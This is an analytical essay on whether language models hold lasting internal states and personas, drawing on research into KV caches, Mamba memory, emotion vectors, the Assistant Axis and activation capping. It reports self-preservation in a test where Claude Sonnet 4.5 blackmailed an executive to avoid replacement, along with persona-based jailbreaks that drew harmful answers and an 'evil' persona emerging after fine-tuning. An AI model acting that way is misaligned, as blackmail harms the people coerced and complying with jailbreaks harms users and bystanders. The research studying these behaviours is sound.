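A transformer's connection weights don't change while it is in use. Anything else that persists from one step to the next is in its context, the text it reads to produce the next token, including its own earlier output. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, it compares that token with the keys of all the tokens so far and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. This operation is called attention, and the attention weights sum to one. Software stores the keys and values in a cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

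Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proves that this cache is a state in the strict sense. If X is the cache and w the next token, then

X(next) = φ(X, w)

and X and w together determine the probabilities of the token after that. The proof relies on the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Later text therefore can't alter keys and values that the model has already computed, and φ only appends new ones. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) uses the same formulation, and *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes a transformer as a recurrent network whose state is a matrix that gains a row with each token.

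GPT-2-small, an early transformer with 12 layers, adds 18,432 numbers to its cache for every token. Mamba-370M, a state-space model with 48 layers, has a recurrent state of about 1.6 million numbers, apart from a short buffer of recent inputs. The transformer's cache exceeds that after 86 tokens. *Key-Value Means* (2026) describes an intermediate design, whose compressed state can stay the same size or grow, for example, with the square root of the text's length.

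Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call language models stateless because nothing survives from one call to the next unless someone puts it back into the context. This is true of the network alone, but an agent consists of the network and its context, and together they have a state for as long as the context exists. Their point still matters in practice, because a user or program that shortens or summarises the context changes the agent's state directly.

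The cache gains entries at every step, so it can never be at a resting point, and the search for slow points doesn't work on it. Researchers can measure something of fixed size, such as the activations at the latest token, but those activations aren't the whole state. Two conversations can have identical activations at that token and still continue differently.

The influence of a cached token can decay even though the token itself does not. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) describes how attention becomes diluted when it spreads over many tokens that match about equally well. If an instruction takes up 20 tokens and every token receives equal weight, the instruction has 10% of the total weight in a context of 200 tokens, 1% at 2,000 and 0.1% at 20,000. This decline has no time constant, because each tenfold reduction takes ten times as much text as the one before. If attention concentrates on the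 instruction instead, the instruction's influence need not decline. An agent could therefore drift from its goal because newer text competes for attention, even though the stored goal is unchanged.

### Windows, loops and sampled words

Real systems limit context length. GPT-2-small can read at most 1,024 tokens, and the simplest way to continue beyond that is to drop the oldest token whenever a new one is added. Pakniyat shows that text generation then becomes a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities on a finite set of contexts, so the definitions of metastability apply in principle.

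GPT-2-small's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length contexts, far too many to list. The theorem of Bovier and colleagues about eigenvalues and exit times doesn't apply, because it covers reversible chains, in which each move is as frequent as its opposite in the long run, and a context window that has moved forward along a text can't normally move back. Researchers would have to group the contexts into a few conditions, such as "in character" and "out of character", and then check that the model settles within each condition much faster than it moves between them.

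The window also behaves like Qian and colleagues' feed-forward chain. A token enters at one end, moves back one place at each step and drops out after 1,024 steps. If the user states a goal once and nobody repeats it, the goal can last a thousand steps without any slow variable and then disappear abruptly. Over many runs, the time the goal lasts would cluster around a typical value, as it would with a ghost attractor. Changing the window's length would distinguish the two explanations.

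Sampling raises another difficulty, because its effects may not fade. In the earlier examples, a random kick away from an attracting slow manifold died out. When a language model samples an unlikely token, that token stays in the context and can influence everything that follows. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Pakniyat proves that text generated this way, without new input, must eventually repeat itself forever, because the number of contexts is finite. But the repeating passage could be astronomically long, so the proof doesn't explain why the small models that Farid measured fall into short loops.

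### When the input keeps changing

Until the next message or tool result arrives, a language model is an autonomous system, meaning that its law of motion doesn't depend on outside input. Pakniyat separates three clocks: the passage through the layers, the production of tokens and the sequence of tool calls. When the model writes a tool call, it stops generating, an outside program runs, and the result enters the context in a single jump. Fenichel's theorem doesn't cover such jumps, which can be large. A search result of several thousand tokens can change most of the context between one generated word and the next.

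There is, however, a theory for input-driven systems that considers how many different stable responses a system has to the same input, rather than where it comes to rest. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) calls that number the echo index. If the index is one, the system's starting state eventually stops affecting its behavior. If it is two, two copies that receive identical input can behave differently indefinitely.

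A simple equation shows how the input affects this number:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

Without input (u = 0), there are attractors at −1 and 1. A constant input stronger than about 0.385 in either direction removes one of them. If u alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 every time unit, a copy that starts near 1 oscillates between about 0.8 and 1.2, and one that starts near −1 oscillates between about −1.2 and −0.8, so there are two stable responses. If u switches every ten units, each input lasts long enough to push both copies to the same side, and only one response remains. After u switches to −0.5, a copy near 1.2 takes about five time units to reach zero because it slows down near the ghost of the attractor that the input removed.

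*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) studies systems that switch between a finite set of such laws. For weak input, the number of stable responses equals the number of attractors without input, and for strong input it falls to one. For intermediate input, it depends largely on the minimum and maximum number of times that each input repeats. A persona would be a stable way of responding to a class of conversations, and whether it persisted after a hostile message could depend on how many times in a row the user sent that message.

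To apply the theory, researchers need a state of fixed size, the attractors for each kind of input, and limits on how long each input repeats. A transformer with a growing cache does not have a state of fixed size.

### Mamba's clock

Mamba's recurrent state does have a fixed size. The model updates each component h of this state roughly as follows:

h(next) = exp(−λΔ)·h(now) + new input

Training fixes the rate λ, while the model calculates the step size Δ afresh from the input at each token. Multiplying the factors for successive tokens gives the fraction of the old value that remains:

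exp(−λΣΔ)

where ΣΔ is the sum of the step sizes. Over 1,000 tokens with λ = 1, a step size of 0.01 leaves about 0.005% of the value, and a step size of 0.001 leaves about 37%. The time constants are 100 and 1,000 tokens respectively. A single token with a step size of 5 would leave only 0.7%. The input therefore sets the clock, and a memory's lifetime in tokens isn't a property of the model alone.

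Within one channel of the state, the same step size Δ multiplies every λ, so the ratio between the fast and slow time scales does not change after training. Different channels can have different step sizes, so a change of topic could create or remove a difference in time scale between them.

Horbatko uses the term "freeze time" for keeping the step size Δ close to zero so that a memory survives. The model has to do this at every irrelevant token. If it fails to distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones, it may preserve or overwrite the wrong content. As long as the average step size over a passage stays above some positive number, the memory decays exponentially.

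The update equation also implies that Mamba has only one stable response to a given text, unless it permanently stops updating its state. Suppose two copies of Mamba start with different states and read the same text. In the first layer, the difference between them shrinks by the retention factor at each step. The second layer then receives nearly the same input in both copies, so its difference shrinks too, and the same happens in each later layer until the copies reach the same state. So if a Mamba agent can hold either of two personas while receiving the same messages from a user, the difference must persist through the agent's own words, which return to it as input.

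Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found components that retain information for a long time. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of up to 128 short facts, such as who likes whom, and asked for one of them. The model recalled facts from the beginning and end of a list better than those from the middle. They then multiplied the retention factors over the whole text and looked for channels in which more than 70% of components kept at least 70% of their initial value. Keeping 70% over 500 tokens requires a time constant of at least about 1,400 tokens.

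These channels clustered in certain layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most such channels, the researchers set the channels' retention factors to zero at the first fact, and recall of that fact fell sharply. Doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect. This is good evidence that a language model's slow components carry information it uses later. It doesn't establish a slow manifold, because the researchers chose the channels by a threshold and didn't test for a gap between them and the rest. The channels also held a fact from a list, not a goal or persona.

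The experiments also showed that the input can easily change how quickly the model forgets. Random words between the list and the question reduced recall, particularly of recent facts. Using the same relation in every sentence of the list, such as "likes", made the model forget more of the middle, which Airlangga and colleagues attribute to larger step sizes.

### A continuum of rates

If language models had a few slow variables and many fast ones, their eigenvalues might show it. In *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, Chae (2026) measured how each block of a model (one layer with all its operations) responds to small changes in its input activations. Each eigenvalue ζ of this response gives a rate −ln|ζ|, which is close to zero for directions that the block barely shrinks.

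In Mamba-370M, the rates spanned about eight powers of ten with no gaps. Chae describes the density of slow rates as proportional to λ^β, where λ now stands for a block's rate and β = 0 would mean an even spread. For texts of 64 to 512 tokens, β stayed near −0.17. By this formula, each tenfold range of rates contains about 6.8 times as many directions as the next slower range. In the earlier *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics* (2026), Chae measured a β of around −0.1 for a transformer, Pythia-410M, using much shorter texts. Taken at face value, these results show that neither model has the time-scale gap that slow-manifold theory requires.

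But each step in this calculation goes from one block to the next, as Chae states, not from one token or message to the next. At a rate of 0.001, a disturbance would need 1,000 blocks to fall to 37% of its original size, and Mamba-370M has only 48. Each block also adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so directions that the correction hardly affects will have eigenvalues near 1 anyway.

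The eigenvalues also leave out what one token passes on to another. In an appendix, Chae considers two tokens whose joint response is the matrix

| | from token 1 | from token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| to token 1 | a | 0 |
| to token 2 | b | a |

Both eigenvalues equal a, whatever the size of b, although b represents everything that the second token receives from the first. The zero is there because later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so the eigenvalues don't depend on terms like b in a text of any length. But memory across a conversation depends entirely on those terms. The spectrum therefore can't show whether a persona persists, just as the eigenvalues of Qian and colleagues' chain couldn't show how long it held a pulse.

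In the same paper, Chae calculated a more relevant quantity for Mamba, λΔ, the rate at which a component of the recurrent state decays from one token to the next. In the layer that Chae examined, these rates ranged from about 10⁻⁷ to above 10⁴, again with no obvious gap. A broad, slowly varying stretch between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² corresponds to time constants of 100 to 100,000 tokens. However, each rate applies to a single token, and a component that decays slowly at one token may decay quickly at the next. Airlangga and colleagues calculated retention over a whole passage, which is a better guide to what lasts.

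### Numbers that a model claims to have in mind

The weights and the text determine a transformer's cache, so the cache can't store a choice that the text leaves open. If a model says it has thought of a number but never writes it down, its later answers can be consistent only if it would arrive at the same number again. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 for this kind of unwritten state in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*.

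In the first test, a user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and, after a fixed acknowledgement, asks whether it is one particular number. The researchers ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If the model had one number in mind each time, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. In another test, the model has to think of four numbers and follow instructions to copy, move and remove them. At the end, the one remaining number must equal one that the model set aside earlier.

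| Model | Reasoning model? | Sum of "yes" rates | Success in the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | no | 1.085 | 2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | no | 1.195 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0 | 3% |
| o3-mini | yes | 0.205 | 97% |
| o4-mini | yes | 0.03 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.64 | 100% |

Many models said "no" to almost every number. But a sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model remembered anything. GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. With little randomness in its sampling, it said "yes" to seven in about 90% of trials and almost never to other numbers. It may have remembered seven, but a general tendency to agree to seven would produce the same answers.

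Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did no better in the first test but often much better in the second. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to these written steps, not to a hidden state. The complete instructions are in the conversation, so a model can wait until the end to pick four numbers and carry out all the instructions.

The third test is less conclusive. The model is told to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished only 13.5% of games without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the missing hidden state. But when they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% of games, so most of its failures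 must have another cause.

Keeping the written reasoning makes a clearer difference. Ordinary chat systems delete a model's reasoning and the corresponding cache entries after each reply. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight reasoning models choose a secret word and respond to guesses. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in the others they asked whether it was one of five candidates that fitted the answers so far. The models were consistent in 2% to 12% of games when their reasoning was deleted, and in 82% to 98% when it was kept.

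Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent can't play such a game properly from the public conversation alone. If two secret words both fit the conversation, the agent is equally likely to give any particular reply under either word, even though the rules may require different replies. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word, because an agent that always chose the same word could play consistently without storing it. Retained reasoning isn't always enough either. When the models played a patient with a hidden illness, Qwen3 32B improved only from 12% to 16%.

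An agent's goal is usually in its instructions, which the model can reread at every step, so these failures don't imply that agents must lose their goals. They matter more for a plan or intention that an agent forms in its reasoning and doesn't also record somewhere else, such as a memory file.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

A mood would be a natural candidate for a slow variable, as aggression was in mice. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for one in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it. They then averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result for each emotion was a direction in the activations, called an emotion vector.

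The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. For example, the "calm" vector was inactive during a user's frantic message and became active when the assistant began its measured reply. In eight short conversations, vector activity at the last token before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The model used similar vectors for any character who was speaking, not only the assistant.

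Earlier text still affected the activation of emotion vectors. In one experiment, a user described a marriage as going well or badly, and both messages then continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the later layers, activation of the "happy" vector differed slightly between the two versions throughout the identical words, and the difference grew just before the reply. In another experiment, the text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. At each mention, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. Attention can therefore recover an emotion from earlier in the text even if it hasn't been active in between.

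Sofroniew and colleagues then searched for a persistent signal. They generated dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion and either expressed it openly, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. They trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the activations while the character spoke. On dialogues not used in training, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance.

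The researchers then applied the classifier to a large collection of ordinary documents. Its signals there were very weak, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues rather than a persistent emotional state. They suggest that if Claude does represent a character's lasting emotional state, it does so either in a form that a linear classifier can't detect or implicitly in the cached keys and values, from which attention can retrieve it when needed.

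The emotion vectors influence behaviour. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 22% of runs of one scenario. Across the blackmail tests, adding the "desperate" vector to the model's activations made blackmail more frequent, and adding the "calm" vector made it less frequent. But the researchers added the vectors throughout each run, so these tests don't show whether desperation lasts on its own. To find out, they would have to add the vector briefly and measure how long its effect continues.

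A persona vector could give a misleading picture of how stable a persona is. The vector might switch on and off from one sentence to the next while the text that supports the persona remains in the context. It might also look steady throughout a conversation because the model derives the same persona from that text at every reply. In that case, editing the text would change the persona immediately.

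## The Assistant persona over a long conversation

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tracked personas through whole conversations, reducing the persona to one number per reply. We can therefore ask whether that number changes slowly by itself or only follows its input, as neuroscientists asked about aggression in mice.

### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. They wrote five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) for each role and combined each prompt with 240 questions, which produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge model rated whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded replies that didn't take on the role and averaged the activations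 over all tokens of the rest, at a layer about halfway through the model. They averaged full and partial performances of a role separately, which gave 377 to 463 "role vectors" per model.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Only 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the result a low-dimensional persona space.

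Part of this simplicity comes from the averaging, which removes most differences in topic and wording. In 18,777 replies to ordinary chat messages, the components of persona space explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The analysis also doesn't measure change over time (shuffling the replies would give the same result), so a low-dimensional persona space need not be a slow manifold.

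The first component has much the same meaning in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie at one end, and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The default Assistant, the model without an assigned role, lies almost at one end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components.

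Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

v = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of all fully played role vectors

A reply's position is the projection of its average activation onto v, and a high value means the reply is like the Assistant. In these models v is similar to the first component, but the researchers recommend using the difference because the first component may mean something else in another model.

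Adding multiples of v to the activations changed behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When they pushed models towards the Assistant, they got fewer harmful answers to prompts that assigned the models a malicious character. The axis therefore influences behaviour, though other directions may too. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas, uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and does not treat it as the unique direction of the Assistant. A slow variable could lie along a direction that the axis does not capture.

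### Four kinds of conversation

To see how the position changes, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play human users. The conversations were about coding, writing, emotional problems people might bring to a therapist, or the philosophy of AI. Each domain had five user profiles with 20 topics each, so every pairing of a tested model with a model playing the user produced 100 conversations in each domain, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models had no system prompt.

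In coding and writing conversations, the average position mostly stayed within the Assistant's usual range, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular literary voice. In therapy and philosophy conversations, all three models moved well away from the Assistant end. Llama moved furthest in discussions of AI subjectivity.

The curves are averages over conversations, so they could hide sudden jumps, as in the earlier two-state example. The users were also told that the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior", so they may have pushed harder as a conversation went on.

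Fifteen turns is also short for an agent. *ContextEcho* (2026) used records of long coding sessions, one of them 9,643 agent steps long, to test 23 models from ten organisations. It reports substantial drift in some models, mainly in their tone and how they describe themselves. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Coding therefore doesn't reliably keep a model in its default persona in long sessions.

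### Predicting the position and the change

Lu and colleagues next asked what moves the model's position on the axis. They converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict where the model's next reply would fall. The latest message predicted that position well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10.

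The model's position was near the Assistant when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations, editing or practical advice. It was farther away after users demanded that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, asked for a distinctive authorial voice, or made emotional confessions.

Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. They add that the message itself depends on the conversation. If they are right, the persona has little inertia and the slow drift comes from the user. But a short calculation that is not in their paper shows that the two R² values don't settle whether they are right.

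Suppose that the model has no memory at all, so that each position is a response to the latest message plus random noise. Let V be the variance of the position and R the share that the message explains. If successive messages are independent, the change is the difference between two independent positions and has a variance of 2V. The latest message still explains only RV of it, because it has no bearing on the previous position. The R² for the change is therefore

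RV/2V = R/2

For the observed values of R, this gives 0.27 to 0.39, about three to four times the reported 0.10, so a memoryless model with independent messages does not fit the data.

The most likely reason that messages predict the position better than the change is that messages within a conversation resemble each other. You can tell from a message about grief that the conversation belongs to the therapy group, where positions are low throughout. This helps to predict the position but not the change, since the previous message was probably also about grief. If the model has no memory, a correlation of about 0.47 to 0.64 between the effects of successive messages would lower the R² for the change to 0.10.

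### Inertia in one equation

A simple equation adds carry-over from one reply to the next:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

Here x(t) is the position of reply t relative to a neutral level, u(t) is the pull of the user message that follows it, and b is how strongly the model responds to that pull. The fraction of the old position that carries over into the next reply is a. The formula used earlier for Markov chains gives a time constant of −1/ln a turns, which is 0.6 turns for a = 0.2 and 19.5 turns for a = 0.95.

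The two values of a give very different behaviour when the pressure stops. Suppose a philosophical exchange has moved the model away from the Assistant and neutral messages follow. With a = 0.2, less than 1% of the displacement remains after three turns. With a = 0.95, 86% remains after three turns and 46% after 15.

While the pressure lasts, however, the two models can look alike. Under a constant pull, the model with a = 0.95 moves gradually, covering 54% of the distance to its final level in 15 turns, while the model with a = 0.2 covers 99% in three turns. But the model with a = 0.2 would also move gradually if the user became a little more insistent with each message, so the therapy and philosophy curves are compatible with both models.

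*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents whose emotional state is a slow variable that the experimenters built in. A program outside the model tracked three emotional quantities (valence, arousal and dominance) and updated them by fixed rules. With the inertia parameter at 0.95, the agent's emotional state in every trial had not recovered by the end of the dialogue, even though the other party had made peace. With a moderate setting, the state persisted but could recover.

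Carry-over cannot by itself explain the low R² for the change. If messages are independent and some noise is added to the equation, that R² becomes R/(2(1 − a)), so inertia raises it. With a = 0.2 and R = 0.53 it is 0.33, compared with 0.27 without memory. Inertia keeps the old position close to the new one, so the latest message accounts for more of what little change there is. In this model, an R² as low as 0.10 requires correlated messages, but once the messages are correlated, the persona may or may not have inertia as well:

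| | No inertia | Strong inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over, a | 0 | 0.8 |
| Time constant | none | 4.5 turns |
| Correlation between successive messages | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Noise variance, relative to the messages' effect | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| R² for the position | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| R² for the change | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both columns match the published results. Researchers could distinguish them by adding the previous position to the regression as a second predictor. Its coefficient would be 0 in the first column and 0.8 in the second. This test could still mislead, because the previous position might be a proxy for something about the conversation that the embedding of the latest message leaves out. A better test would hold the message fixed and vary what came before it.

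### The same question after different histories

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for behaviours simpler than a persona. They had models answer sequences of related questions and recorded whether each answer contained a factual error, a refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They modelled each behaviour as a Markov chain with two states, "present" and "absent". The probabilities of staying in each state sum to 1 plus the chain's second eigenvalue, so a sum of 1 means the last answer has no influence on the next.

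For refusals, the sum averaged 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions, which gives eigenvalues of 0.57 and 0.59 and time constants of about 1.8 and 1.9 turns. For factual errors, the sums were only 1.12 and 1.13, which give time constants of about half a turn. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, most of the persistence disappeared.

Simhi and colleagues interpret this as a loss of carry-over in incoherent conversations. But similar questions tend to produce similar answers even in a model without memory, and shuffling removes that similarity too. In another test, with Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the question fixed and compared answers that followed a refusal with answers that did not. The sums for the two refusal sets were 1.17 and 1.05. They consider this consistent with their main results, and the sums remain above 1, but most of the apparent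 inertia is gone. The two tests are not perfectly comparable, since the second used one model and only questions that had produced both outcomes.

A related problem affects claims that drift settles at an equilibrium. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) told models to rewrite a text under fixed constraints while a user made increasingly incompatible requests over eight turns. At each turn they measured how far a model's token probabilities differed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They then fitted a line relating the change in this divergence to its current value, and interpreted the negative slope as a restoring force.

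Independent random numbers would also give a negative slope, because the number after an unusually high one is probably lower. Their expected slope is −1, and their expected R² is 0.5. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders of the task, Dongre and colleagues found a slope of −1.05 and an R² of 0.49. For the 8B model, the slope was −1.43 and the R² was 0.72. In the equation above, a is 1 plus the slope, so a is about −0.05 for the larger model, which means it has practically no memory. The divergence stayed within bounds, as they report, but a restoring force in the sense of slow-manifold theory would produce a gradual return over several turns.

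### From one turn to the next

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a persona in one turn affects behaviour in the next. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns at different positions on the axis. They followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The model gave harmful answers to the second request more often when its first reply was further from the Assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

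This is partial evidence of carry-over. The role prompt was still in the context during the second turn, so it could have caused both the first reply's position and the second reply's harmfulness, even if neither affected the other. Position also doesn't fully account for harmfulness, since the angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the earlier conversation, by comparing agents whose persona remains in the system prompt with agents whose persona remains only in the earlier conversation.

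Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin intervened more directly in *Where is the Mind?*. They gave Qwen 3 32B a finished conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored keys and values at the model's own earlier words by about 15% along the Assistant Axis in 16 of the layers. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (Assistant) to 9 (the conscious persona).

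So the model's present persona depends partly on activations stored during its earlier replies, not only on the latest message. This result comes from a single model and conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary. They edited all the earlier replies at once, so it doesn't give a time constant. Editing only one reply and repeating the question after one, five and ten further turns would show how quickly that reply's influence fades. The influence might not fade as the equation assumes, because in the equation an old reply can act only through the replies after it, whereas attention can access it directly.

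Their other experiment suggests that the persona is active only some of the time. They held the model near the Assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies, but not while it read the user's messages. During those messages, its position was nearly the same as in a run without intervention. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading, and recovers its own persona from the cache when it replies. In this respect, the persona is more like the emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues studied in Claude than the aggression variable in mice, which stayed high between attacks.

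### An Assistant attractor?

In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, Qwen returned to its default persona. In the first message, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position moved far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back toward the Assistant. After several explanations, it was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

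Qwen's position on the axis returned to normal after messages of the kind that raise it anyway, and a model without memory would do the same. A return under neutral messages would be better evidence of "the presence of an Assistant attractor", which Lu and colleagues say the example demonstrates. With its position back to normal, Qwen still complied half the time, so the broker prompt or the earlier answers were still having an effect that the axis did not capture.

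*ContextEcho* tested a brief exchange of about 78 tokens, which it calls an anchor. Adding the anchor once after a long coding session largely restored the assistant's usual tone in all 23 models. This looks like a fast response, but a strong enough message could also move a persona with a lot of inertia. The two cases would differ in how long the effect lasts, which would be about 20 turns with a = 0.95 and one or two with a = 0.2. *ContextEcho* placed the anchor immediately before the test, so its result is consistent with both.

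### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also found a way to keep a model near the Assistant by force. Activation capping checks the activation h at each token and corrects it if its projection onto the axis is too low:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The angle brackets stand for the projection, v has length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the projection stays at 7. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. The component perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

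The best setting for τ was the 25th percentile of the projections in the original role-playing data, which is close to the Assistant's average. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training by assigning it a character) fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation, the uncapped Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified the messages as signs of serious distress.

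These results are good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour, but they don't show that the model tends to return to the Assistant persona. A restoring force is part of the system's own dynamics and acts on a displaced state after the outside push has ended. The cap is an outside push that a program applies at every token, at a threshold the researchers chose.

In the equation, capping replaces x(t+1) with τ whenever it would fall lower, but leaves a and b unchanged. Under steady pressure from the user, the model's position stays at τ while the cap is on. When the cap is removed, the position starts to fall at the same rate as it would have without the cap. In a real conversation, the replies written under the cap would remain in the context and might slow the fall. An experiment that removed the cap halfway through a conversation would therefore measure how much the model's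 own earlier replies stabilise its persona.

### The Waluigi claim

The idea that personas are attractors predates these measurements. In March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that training a model to play a good character makes it easier to bring out the opposite character. Nardo called these opposites "waluigis", after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi, and also claimed that they are attractor states of the model. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply to the post, separates the attractor claim from the first claim and names it the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture.

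The argument for collapse is that a villain can pretend to be good for a long time, so good behaviour never quite rules out a villain, but one openly villainous act rules out a sincere hero. In Markov chain terms, a model could move from good to bad but not back, so a long enough conversation would always end badly.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post called this informal argument "a bit suspect" and doubted that it would hold for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. To see the difficulty, suppose that a model gives a 5% probability to its character being a villain in disguise, and writes text to match that probability. Even if every villain eventually drops the disguise and none reforms, only 5% of conversations end with a villain. In the others, each good act makes a disguise less probable. For all conversations to collapse, sincere heroes would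 also have to keep turning into villains.

Later evidence gives little support to collapse as a general rule. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed models with assigned personas through long dialogues. The models gradually lost their personas' knowledge, style and character, and their personality scores moved towards those of the same models without a persona, rather than towards the opposite of the assigned persona.

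*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a theorem closer to Nardo's first claim. It treats a model as a weighted mixture of components. Under certain conditions, strengthening a "Luigi" component while keeping the overall behaviour nearly unchanged forces the weight of an opposed component to rise. The theorem is about the composition of a model and doesn't imply that a conversation moves towards the opposed component over time.

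The best evidence for a bad attractor concerns the "evil" persona that can appear after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Beckmann and Butlin note that fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifts models in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on dangerous sports advice. They also cite a 2026 study by Ududec and colleagues, in which models that had entered this persona during a conversation were difficult to steer back. The first finding is about training, but the second would be hysteresis within a conversation if the messages used to steer the models back were as strong as those that had led them into the persona. Testing the collapse conjecture would also require counting how often models enter the evil persona in ordinary conversations and how often they leave it without help.

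## Language models talking to each other

When two language models talk only to each other, no user can sustain or disrupt a persona. After the opening prompt, the conversation depends only on the models, their transcript and random sampling. Such conversations are the closest that language models come to the autonomous systems for which mathematicians defined attractors, and researchers have reported several "attractor states" in them. Runs that repeatedly end in the same state suggest an attractor, but an attractor must also draw the conversation back after a disturbance. A metastable state must last for many turns.

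### The conversation as a Markov chain

With a fixed context window, a self-conversation is the kind of Markov chain that Pakniyat described. If the window holds K tokens and the vocabulary contains T, there are T^K full contexts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that this chain has a single stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies for the contexts that doesn't depend on the opening prompt. While the window is filling, the text only grows, so the chain never returns to a shorter context. Once the window is full, the model can get from any full context to any other in K steps, because it gives every token a nonzero probability.

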